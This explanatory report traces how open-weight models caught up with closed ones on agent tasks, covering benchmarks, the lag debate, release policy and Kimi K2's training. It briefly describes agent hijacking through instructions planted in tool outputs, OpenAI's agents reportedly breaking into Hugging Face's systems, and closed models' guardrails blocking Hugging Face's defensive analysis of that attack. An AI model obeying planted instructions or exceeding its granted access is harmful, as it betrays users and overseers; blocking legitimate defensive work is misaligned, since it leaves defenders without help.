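# How open-weight models narrowed the gap with closed models on agent tasks, 2024–2025

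## Open-weight models, agents and the tests that compare them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, are published by its developer for anyone to download and run. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and customers can use it only through a product or a programming interface. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed. In 2024 and 2025 four Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba (with its Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM), released open-weight models that came within months of the best closed ones on published tests of agent work. In agent work, a model completes a task by taking a series of actions itself, such as calling other programs, repairing software or operating a computer. Researchers disagree about how much of the catch-up is real, how to measure it and whether it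 can last. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models overall on 3 December 2026, and Amazon Ergo, released two days earlier, led those from the United States.

### Weights and licences

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware, train it further on their own data, and keep using the same version after the developer has moved to a newer one. Releasing the weights alone does not make a model open source as software engineers use the term. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models*, an open-source model generally comes with its architecture, training code and data sets, whereas OpenAI released only the final parameters of its gpt-oss models in August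 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that most developers of open-weight models do not fully disclose their training data. Without seeing that data, outsiders cannot rule out that a model was trained on the test used to evaluate it.

The terms are still used loosely. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), ranks the model among "open-source" models, although what Moonshot released was the weights. A year later, the company's materials for Kimi K3 used "open weight" throughout, which the software developer Willison noted with approval in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

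Open-weight models come with widely different licences. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the material provided they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 is about as permissive and adds an explicit grant of patent rights. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a "modified MIT" licence with one extra condition, which Willison reproduces: a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Restricted-use licences are stricter. Under the Kimi K3 licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. These thresholds exempt most users and mainly affect large firms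 that host models for others.

### Total and active parameters

Nearly all the large open-weight models of 2025 share a design called mixture-of-experts. An ordinary, or "dense", model uses every parameter to process every token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into separate blocks called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Kimi K2 has 384 experts in such a layer. The router selects eight for each token, and one further expert processes every token.

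Such a model therefore has both a total and an active parameter count. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters in total, and whoever runs the model must store all of them. It uses 32.6 billion of them, about 3%, to process a given token, and these active parameters largely determine how much computing each token takes. DeepSeek-V3, whose design Moonshot followed closely, has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active.

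Moonshot added experts because, in small-scale runs with the number of active parameters held fixed, more experts lowered the prediction error. To reach the same error, a design with 48 experts for every active one needed 1.69 times less computation than a design with eight, and 1.15 times less than a design with 32, which is DeepSeek-V3's ratio. Adding experts also made the infrastructure more complicated. Kimi K3.1 Pro follows the same pattern at a larger scale, with 2.8 trillion total and about 104 billion active parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

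### The agent loop and the harness

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads its task and proposes an action, the program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or some limit stops it. Because the model produces only text, it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a program to run and the values to pass to it.

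Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, give the example of a shopper who wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order, so the agent cannot do both. It has to look up the order, work out what each option would save, and report the two sums. The shopper prefers the larger saving, which is the return. Once the shopper confirms, the model writes a call of roughly this form:

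```
{"tool": "return_delivered_order_items",
 "arguments": {"item_ids": ["2366567022"],
               "order_id": "#W2890441",
               "payment_method_id": "credit_card_1061405"}}
```

The shop's software then changes the database and returns a confirmation or an error, which the model reads before its next step. Because the model also reads any web pages and e-mails its tools return, an attacker can plant instructions in them to divert it from the user's task. Security researchers call this agent hijacking.

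The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, the standing instructions and any memory the agent keeps, and it sets the budget of steps, tokens or time. The same model can score very differently in different harnesses. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software-repair tasks, GPT-4 solved 2.7% with an early harness that retrieved files for the model to read and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). A lead of a few points between two models tested in different harnesses may therefore be weak evidence that one model is better.

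It therefore matters who ran a test. Developer-reported scores come from the model's maker, which also chose the settings. In an outside test, someone else runs all the models, ideally in one harness. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a benchmark of 191 long tasks, fixes both the environment and the tools so that any remaining differences come from the models. SWE-bench's main ranking mixes simple loops with elaborate systems that make several attempts and review them, so its team also publishes a "Bash Only" ranking that compares the language models directly. Neither approach helps if the tasks were in a model's training data. Held-out tests guard against this by not making their tasks public.

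### What the main tests contain

Six public tests recur in developers' announcements and in outside comparisons.

SWE-bench Verified tests agents on software repair. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built the original version, *SWE-bench* (2023), from GitHub, the site where programmers report faults as "issues" and propose fixes as "pull requests". They started with about 90,000 pull requests in 12 Python projects and kept those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, and that made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks. In each, the agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must edit the code to resolve the issue. Much of the difficulty lies in finding the right place to edit, because the average issue is 195 words long and the average project has 438,000 lines, of which the human fix changed about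 33. The edit is graded automatically with tests the agent doesn't see. The tests that failed before the human fix must now pass, and the tests that already passed must still pass.

Hidden tests can be unfair. In one task OpenAI describes, the issue describes a function that ignores one of its settings, but a solution could pass only by raising a warning in the exact words the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not read. OpenAI therefore hired 93 Python developers to check 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and discarded every task in which any reviewer found a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of them. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, from the rest. These tasks tend to be easy. The reviewers judged that 196 would take a competent developer under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. OpenAI warned at the time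 that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of this public material. The page where the research group Epoch AI publishes its own runs of the test, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

Terminal-Bench covers almost anything a person can do by typing commands, not just repairing code. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines a terminal agent as one that works mainly by running commands and reading the text that comes back. Tasks in the first version of Terminal-Bench, from May 2025, included building the Linux kernel from source and fitting peaks in a light spectrum whose file used the wrong units for the obvious method. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has a written instruction, an isolated software environment (a container), a set of checks that run at the end, and a reference solution.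 The score is the share of tasks whose checks pass. Terminal-Bench's makers also wrote a deliberately simple agent, Terminus, which gives every model the same single tool, a terminal window that the model operates by sending keystrokes.

Terminal-Bench scores need a version number because a score on one version does not carry over to another. In November 2025, *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) announced a harder set of 89 tasks to replace the original 80, partly because some of the originals had proved unstable. One depended on downloading from YouTube, whose defences against bots kept changing. By August 2026 the test had reached version 4.0, with 66 tasks from a new set, according to *Agentic Coding*, a page by Snorkel AI, a data company that contributed tasks.

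τ-bench places the agent between a customer and a company's database. A second language model plays the customer, working from a script that the agent cannot see, and the agent must follow a written company policy. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The grader ignores the course of the conversation and checks two things: whether the final database matches the single correct outcome, and whether the agent's messages contained the information the customer needed. In the water-bottle case the agent passes if the return is its only change to the database and it has stated both sums. Yao and colleagues concede that this can be too lenient, since an agent that makes the return without asking for confirmation breaks the policy and still passes.

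The τ-bench paper also introduced a measure of reliability, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeded in *c* of *n* recorded runs, the estimate for that task is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the number of ways to choose *k* successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any *k* runs. The test's score is the average over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of eight has a pass@4 of 69/70, or nearly 99%, and a pass^4 of 1/70, or about 1.4%. A programmer who can try several patches and keep the one that works may care about pass@k, while an airline with thousands of callers has more reason to look at pass^k. The two measures are equal for a single attempt, and τ-bench reports this figure, pass^1, by default.

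In τ-bench, only the agent can act. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, as in real technical support, where the agent must talk a caller through switching off airplane mode. Its 114 tasks are a sample from 2,285 possible combinations of small faults from 15 groups. The grader checks the end state, such as whether the phone has service. Tying the simulated customer to a simulated phone also made the customer more reliable. The customer's error rate was 16%, with 6% critical errors, compared with 40% and 12% in the older retail domain. Those retail error rates are a reason for caution when two models differ by only a few points on retail tasks.

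The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard focuses more narrowly on the tool call itself. Given a request and descriptions of the available functions, a model must write the correct call or calls. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the paper that describes the test, grades calls by their syntax tree, comparing the function name and arguments with the accepted answer without running anything. This makes it easier to cover thousands of functions. Some items offer no suitable function, and the model should then abstain. Successive versions have moved towards agent work. According to the documentation for EvalScope, a testing toolkit, web search and memory tasks make up 40% of the overall score in version 4, and conversations of several turns make up 30%. Single calls on curated functions, single calls on user-contributed functions, and abstention count for 10% each.

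OpenAI's BrowseComp tests how persistently agents search the web. It has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that the question writers confirmed that existing models, including an early version of OpenAI's research agent, could not answer them. Because a correct answer can be worded in several ways, testers often have another model judge it. Running all the questions is expensive, and some reported scores cover only part of the test. That paper uses a subset of 120 questions, about a tenth of the total, and *BrowseMaster* (2025) drew 200 at random because of search costs.

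*OSWorld* (2024) tests agents on screen rather than in text, with 369 tasks in a real operating system, mostly Ubuntu Linux. The agent controls the keyboard and mouse freely in ordinary programs. *Agent S* (2024) lists the LibreOffice suite, the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird mail program, the image editor GIMP and others, with some tasks that span several of them. Each task has a hand-written script that inspects the result and scores it, as *AgentStore* (2024) notes. Some testers give the agent only screenshots, while others add the accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen that makes them easier for the model to locate.

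Comparisons based on such tests take two forms. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed and the best open-weight model on one date. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level and an open-weight model reaching it. A ten-point gap may represent two months of progress in one year and eight in another, so the score gap and the lag can change differently. A further measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

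### Where open models started

In 2023 open models were barely usable as agents. Liu and colleagues, in *AgentBench* (2023), tested more than two dozen models in eight environments, including a command line, a database, a card game and web shopping. They scaled the scores so that an average model would get about 1. GPT-4 scored 4.01, while the best open-weight model, Meta's CodeLlama 34B, scored 0.96. The comparison included no open model above 70 billion parameters, so size probably explains part of the gap. In the same year, Jimenez and colleagues found that CodeLlama was the only open family that could take in enough text for SWE-bench, and without extra training its models tended to answer with placeholders or unrelated code. As late as June 2024, only two of the twelve models in the τ-bench paper had open weights, and one of them, Llama 3 70B, was the only model in the study without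 built-in support for tool calls.

Two open-weight releases in the second half of 2024 narrowed the gap with closed models, at least on general tests. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model released in July, supported tool calls. Raschka calculates that it arrived 71 days after the first closed model at the same level on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. In September Alibaba released Qwen2.5, whose largest open version had 72 billion parameters. Alibaba's own report described that version as competitive with the Llama model, which was more than five times its size.

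The following year's releases came mainly from China, and most had permissive licences. DeepSeek kept the same parameter counts from V3 to V3.2, so any gains in the later versions came from training and other changes rather than size. Much of that training took place in training environments, which are workspaces with tasks and automatic grading. Some of it may have involved distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

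| Release | Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671B | 37B | DeepSeek's own, with use restrictions |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 671B | 37B | MIT |
| April 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 235B | 22B | Apache 2.0 |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1.04T | 32.6B | Modified MIT |
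| July 2025 | Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B | Alibaba | 480B | 35B | Apache 2.0 |
| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | 355B | 32B | MIT |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 117B | 5.1B | Apache 2.0 |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 671B | 37B | MIT |
| September 2025 | GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | 355B | 32B | MIT |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 1.04T | 32.6B | Modified MIT |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 671B | 37B | MIT |
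| December 2025 | GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 355B | 32B | MIT |

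## The main views on the gap and its consequences

Observers disagree about how far the best open-weight models are behind closed ones, and about whether it is good that they are close. Most of the published argument dates from 2026, by which time open models were good enough at agent work for companies to consider replacing closed models with them.

### Catching up faster each time

The fullest case for a short and shrinking lag comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap opens and closes in cycles. A closed laboratory pulls well ahead by turning promising research into an impressive model and selling it widely. Its rivals then work out what it did and reproduce it, sometimes with the help of distillation. "Nothing stays secret forever," Cloutier and colleagues write,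 so the question is how long the copying takes. They count three cycles so far: early scaling, reasoning and, since 2025, agents. By their measurements, the time open developers took to match the closed model that began each cycle roughly halved from one cycle to the next, falling to five to six months for agents.

Closed laboratories hold finished models back for safety testing, so they have better models in-house than release dates imply, and open models look closer than they are. Cloutier and colleagues point out that such delays are nothing new. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, while they estimate a delay of about 114 days for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. Longer delays therefore can't explain why catch-up times have fallen. A more serious limit is that the trend rests on only three cycles. Catch-up time is also measured from the model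 that opened each cycle, so an open model can count as having caught up when newer closed models are already well ahead.

Know-how has spread fast among Chinese developers. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, noted in November 2025 that some of the laboratories with top scores had begun work on foundation models only after DeepSeek's rise. He also wrote that many Chinese companies had needed just six months to roughly match the best open models (quoted in Willison, 2025).

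Some advocates and developers of open models go further than SemiAnalysis. According to Lambert's *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (2026), Z.ai's founder told Elon Musk in June 2026 that open-weight models would match Fable before the first quarter of 2027. In July Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, said open models were "no longer playing catch-up". Its September update put the lag at about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The article also notes that Mozilla's chief technology officer had described the report as partly advocacy.

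Other statements by open developers are more cautious. Tang Jie of Z.ai said in January 2026 that the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed at all, the Jamestown Foundation reports. Moonshot conceded that its Kimi K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", in a statement quoted by Lawfare. A company has little to gain from understating its own product, so the concession is somewhat credible.

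### A wider gap than the scores suggest

Sceptics accept that open models have improved but distrust published scores as a measure of how much. Even if a model never saw a public test's tasks in training, its developer may have built training environments that closely resemble them, which can raise the model's score more than its ability at other tasks. Cloutier and colleagues concede that this is easy to do. They ran most of their tests themselves and chose newer ones to limit memorisation, but scores from independent runs can still be inflated by training aimed at the test.

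Closed developers can train for tests too, so the sceptics need to explain why open models would gain more from it. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert thinks Chinese open-weight laboratories focus slightly more on benchmark scores than comparable American laboratories do, because they depend on the story that they are keeping up with the frontier to raise money and win users. Closed laboratories also have many customers who bring them real problems every day, and can train on what they learn. But in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), Lambert calls it naive to think that training for tests explains all of the Chinese models' performance, and he regards the models as strong.

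If the sceptics are right, open models should do worse on unfamiliar or held-out tests than on popular public ones. Lambert named two tests on which they were very far behind in April 2026: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own evaluations instead of relying on developers' figures. CAISI (2026) judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That six-month lag is somewhat longer than Mozilla's estimate, but Cloutier and colleagues also report that GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six months, so the optimists and the official testers agree on this pair of models. On cyber skills, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model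 only four months older.

Reports from daily use also give the sceptics some support, though they are harder to interpret. Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, tried Kimi K3 on his own programming in July 2026. In Lambert and Brand's podcast *Open models recap*, he says that K3's code was simpler and easier to read than that of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but that Codex then found unusual cases K3 had missed. The SemiAnalysis team prefers Anthropic's Fable for its own work, even though K3 may score higher on the team's composite, because benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for real work and because Anthropic has built better products around its model. The second reason concerns the harness as much as the weights.

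Outside tests can also underestimate open models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not tune its set-up for the open models it tested, and says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it probably underestimated them slightly. A faulty hosted copy may lower a model's results more. In early 2026, users complained that Qwen3.5 behaved oddly on unfamiliar tasks, and Lambert writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that errors in Alibaba's own service may have caused some of this.

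### A frontier that keeps moving

Lambert himself thinks no single number can describe the gap. The figure people quote most often comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about ten tests into one score. Two models can have nearly the same average while one is far worse at a particular kind of work. When he presented the Olmo models he helped build at the research institute Ai2, he argued against averaging across tests at all.

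His deeper objection is that the work that defines the frontier changes every 12 to 18 months. After ChatGPT appeared, developers competed on chat, mathematics and simple code. During 2025 the competition moved to complex coding and simpler agent tasks. By April 2026 the closed laboratories were pushing into accounting, law and health care, where an agent needs expert knowledge and often has to use specialised software. Testers get better at measuring a kind of work the longer developers compete on it, so the published gap is most reliable for work that will soon be less important.

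On this account, open developers do well at coding because GitHub holds vast amounts of public code and a program can check many answers automatically. These advantages may not carry over to newer kinds of work, where the data is more often private. Lambert also describes a market in training environments, similar to the one for chip factories, in which a few American laboratories pay enormous sums for the newest environments and their followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. The followers can therefore keep pace on established tasks but remain late to new ones.

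OpenAI and Anthropic charge a premium for coding agents, and many of their customers would like to save money by switching to a far cheaper open model. If coding ability levelled off, the premium would come to depend on habit, customer relationships and product design. Lambert argues that, to sustain their growth, these companies have to keep finding valuable tasks that open models can't yet do. He therefore describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", and in February 2026 he expected them to stay six to nine months behind.

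Brand, who helped SemiAnalysis choose its tests, thinks asking how many months open models are behind confuses the debate, because each side picks the benchmarks that suit it. In his view, the leading open and closed models are both good enough for many coding tasks, and the price is falling. But the strongest closed models will probably dominate the search for new proofs and drugs for a long time, and their developers increasingly restrict who can use them. The gap may therefore hardly affect a software company but leave a drug researcher without an open alternative.

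An open model's arrival could be dated from its announcement, the release of its weights, or the point at which other people can make practical use of it. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 before it published the weights, and Lambert thought another month might pass before other companies could train and run so large a model at scale.

SemiAnalysis and Lambert both think that a new kind of work reopens the gap, so they agree more than their headlines suggest. Cloutier and colleagues measure how quickly open developers match the model that started the new cycle, whereas Lambert looks at what the closed laboratories have moved on to by then. His argument is harder to test, because one can always say that the work open models have mastered is no longer at the frontier. It does imply that the lag should be longer on newer kinds of work than on coding, but he admits that there is very little evidence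 about the newest kinds.

His own forecast has not been accurate so far either. He expected the gap to grow as American laboratories added computing power. In June 2026 he judged GLM-5.2 to be the first open model that felt right as a general agent, and wrote that he was surprised. This was 204 days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the closed model he had set as the threshold. A month later he told Brand that the gap seemed to be shrinking instead.

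### The case for wide access

Supporters of open weights argue that access spreads the benefits of AI and reduces dependence on a few firms. Their most prominent statement is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft published in July after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. More than 200 companies and organisations signed it, including Mozilla, Lambert's Interconnects, and Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models.

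Much of the letter concerns cost and control. It argues that with open weights, a hospital, factory or start-up can build on an advanced model without training one, use a small specialised model for routine work and pay frontier prices only for the hardest problems. It can also keep its data on its own systems and worry less about a supplier cutting it off. The signatories also expect more competition among model developers and among firms that sell chips, cloud services and applications. They want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared data sets and testing tools, and avoid early restrictions on open models. They also want the government to target unlawful extraction from closed models without restricting distillation in general.

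Similar reasoning had already shaped US policy. In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the Trump administration encouraged open-weight models partly because start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider, and many businesses and agencies hold sensitive data that they can't send to one. A bill by Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), which a House subcommittee passed on 1 September 2026, would direct the Department of Commerce to support the use of American open models. Governments elsewhere have a further motive. Lambert expects open models to be the only practical way for many countries to get a first foothold in AI of their own.

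The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that secrecy also has risks, because a handful of closed models creates a few single points of failure, with flaws that outsiders can't easily find. Tang Jie similarly argues in an internal memo that safety comes from broad participation and oversight, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* (Zhipu is Z.ai's former name). The article notes that Tang's company profits from openness. He was also at odds with officials in Beijing, who were reportedly considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models.

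This side's best example is an incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models. Brand recounts that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with GPT and Claude, the models' guardrails blocked the work, and it had to use GLM-5.2, a less capable open model from China. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a newsletter piece published that month, presents the episode as a reversal of the usual story, in which closed models protect people from attackers who use open ones. Lambert considers it a strong argument against banning Chinese models, because a ban would deprive American defenders of tools that attackers elsewhere could still use.

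### The case for caution

AISI acknowledges many of the same benefits, including private hosting, adaptation and safety research that needs access to the weights, but it worries about the control a developer gives up. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, repair safeguards when someone finds a way round them, ban users or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses these options, and anyone can remove the safeguards and pass on copies. AISI concludes that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

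On this view the lag is useful because it gives defenders time. If a closed model can find serious flaws in widely used software, organisations with access to it can repair those flaws before an open model catches up. AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months for recent models' cyber skills, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months.

Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change tactics in a week. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, replies that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more, a claim Papadatos calls overstated.

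Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argues in a July 2026 response to the open letter that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a defence would take years. He nevertheless opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Leading open models may not remain harmless for long, as *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

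### The means to deploy

Both the hopes and the fears above depend on how many people can use an open model well, which takes more than downloading it. Lambert developed this argument after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model's skill at attacking software led some commentators to warn against any open equivalent. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he replied that this capability requires the weights, a harness with tools the model can use, and the computing power and software to run it. He guessed, with heavy caveats, that running a model of 8 trillion parameters would take around 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost something like $10,000 a day. Many organisations could pay that, though far fewer than could download the weights.

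Open models also face practical obstacles in ordinary business. A closed laboratory can design its model, harness, tools and servers to work together. Lambert argued on Interconnects in June 2026 that an open developer has to build for many set-ups it doesn't control, and that its users rely on several companies to fit the parts together. Mozilla was optimistic about the capability of open models, but found that they handled about a third of AI use and earned only 4% of the revenue. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) reported that businesses still favoured closed systems because deployment, support and governance were harder with open ones. Lambert expects open models to spread more slowly as a result, often through companies that install one for a repetitive task and then leave it in place for years.

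Hardware is less of an obstacle for anyone willing to use a hosting company, because the company supplies the chips. Fireworks, one such company, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Hardware probably matters most to users who must keep their work away from any host, including criminals and hospitals with private records.

### Why the two debates are separate

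People's estimates of the lag do not reliably predict whether they favour open release. Mozilla and AISI give fairly similar figures, though for different skills, but Mozilla campaigns for open models while AISI warns defenders to hurry. Tang doubted that the gap had narrowed but still advocates openness. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, a forum essay, assumes a lag of 6 to 12 months and treats it as alarming, because most proposed defences depend on keeping the weights away from bad actors. Lambert assumed a delay of 6 to 18 months and called it "a total blessing" that gives people time to study each new capability in closed models before an open version arrives.

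One plausible explanation, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is that the effects of open models are hard to measure, so people tend to stress the benefits or risks for whatever they already cared about most. Commercial interest also plays a part. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the discussion shallow.

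Many people are both hopeful and worried about open models catching up. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) accepts that open models catch up within a few months and proposes tiered release based on demonstrated safety. In testimony to the Senate, Ramzanali (2026) asked for mandatory testing before deployment but insisted that no test should lead to a ban on open weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai itself delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August 2026 to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws.

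The length of the lag still affects how strongly people hold their positions. Lambert was relatively calm about cyberattacks partly because of the lag. He published "Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?" on Interconnects on 30 October 2026, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures.

### The cruxes

- Do developers' scores hold up when someone else runs the test, especially on tasks that the developers could not have seen? A large drop would support the sceptics.
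- Do open models do equally well across different kinds of agent work? Lambert's argument leads one to expect a short lag in coding and a longer one in newer or less public kinds of work.
- How long is the lag, and between which two events should one measure it?
- Can open developers keep it short? They need money, chips and training environments, and closed laboratories may become more secretive about their best models.
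- Who can run a capable open model as an agent, at what price and with how good a harness? If few can, wide access will bring less benefit and less danger than either side expects.
- What happens to safeguards after release, and do defenders gain more than attackers from having the same model?

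## How open models were trained for agent work

Sceptics suspect that open models' agent scores come partly from training on tasks like those in the tests, rather than from general skill. The developers' technical reports offer some evidence, because they describe the training tasks and occasionally compare versions trained in different ways.

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text and code. This gives it broad knowledge but little experience of agent work. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* notes that long-term planning and tool use are rare in ordinary text. Developers add these skills in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good work. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Fine-tuning needs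 many examples worth copying, and reinforcement learning needs tasks that a computer can grade. In 2025, developers of open models found ways to produce both in bulk.

### Kimi K2's base model

Moonshot pre-trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Good human text is limited, so Moonshot tried to get more out of each document by having a language model rewrite it in different styles. It tested this on an early version of K2 with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model answered 23.8% of the questions correctly after ten passes through the original text, 27.4% after ten passes through a single rewritten version, and 28.9% after one pass through ten different rewritten versions.

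The company also developed MuonClip, an optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's weights after each batch of data). In earlier experiments, models trained with the Muon optimizer learned more from the same data than models trained with AdamW, a standard optimizer, but training tended to become unstable in larger models. The instability came from attention, the mechanism that scores each earlier token to decide how much it should influence the next one. In a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model, these scores soon passed 1,000, which usually leads to sudden jumps in error and can ruin a training run. MuonClip keeps Muon but shrinks the weights that produce any attention score above 100, and K2 completed pre-training with it without any sudden jumps in error.

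K2 has 64 attention heads (units that compute attention in parallel), half as many as DeepSeek-V3. Its developers chose the smaller number to suit agents, which read long records of their own earlier steps. In small trial runs, doubling the number of heads reduced the prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2%. With 128,000 tokens of input, doubling it would have increased the computation needed to run K2 by 83%.

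### Tools, agents and tasks for Kimi K2

Moonshot simulated most of the tools in K2's fine-tuning examples because real systems, though best for training, are expensive to set up in large numbers and often hold private data.

Its pipeline begins with tool specifications, which state what a tool does and which inputs it needs. The developers took more than 3,000 real specifications from GitHub that followed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside programs. Language models then generated over 20,000 more by dividing broad categories, such as financial trading and robot control, into narrower applications and designing tools for each.

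Moonshot created thousands of agents by combining different sets of these tools with different standing instructions. For each agent, it generated tasks ranging from simple to complex. Every task came with a rubric that listed the criteria for success, the tools the agent should use and what to check along the way.

Language models then act out the tasks. One plays a user with a particular personality and way of talking. A tool simulator generates the response to each call, keeps track of what earlier calls changed, and sometimes returns a partial failure or an odd result. A judge model compares each trajectory (the full record of messages, calls and results) with the rubric and discards those that don't meet it. Moonshot says this produced tens of thousands of varied training examples.

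### One task from specification to training example

Suppose, as an invented example, that a language model starts from the category of transport and logistics and narrows it to refrigerated deliveries. It designs tools to look up a shipment, list carriers with free space and move a booking. Moonshot usually describes tools to K2 in TypeScript, a programming language, because this takes less text than the more common JSON format. The specification for moving a booking might look like this:

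```
// Move a refrigerated shipment to a new carrier and date
type rebook_shipment = (_: {
  shipment_id: string,
  carrier_id: string,
  date: string
}) => any;
```

The pipeline gives an agent these tools and instructions to help a delivery firm's customers and never to change a booking without the customer's consent. It then generates a task in which a florist is expecting tulips on Thursday but needs them on Wednesday, and will pay at most €40 extra. According to the rubric, the agent must find the shipment before changing anything, choose a refrigerated carrier, state the extra cost, wait for consent, and leave exactly one booking, for Wednesday.

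A model plays a florist who is in a hurry and forgets to give the shipment number. The agent asks for it, looks up the shipment and finds two suitable carriers, one for €25 extra and one for €35. It proposes the cheaper one, and the florist agrees. When the agent tries to book, the simulator returns an error because the last space has just been taken. The florist has agreed only to the €25 option, so the agent asks before booking the €35 one. The florist agrees, the agent makes the booking, the simulator updates its records, and the agent confirms the date and price.

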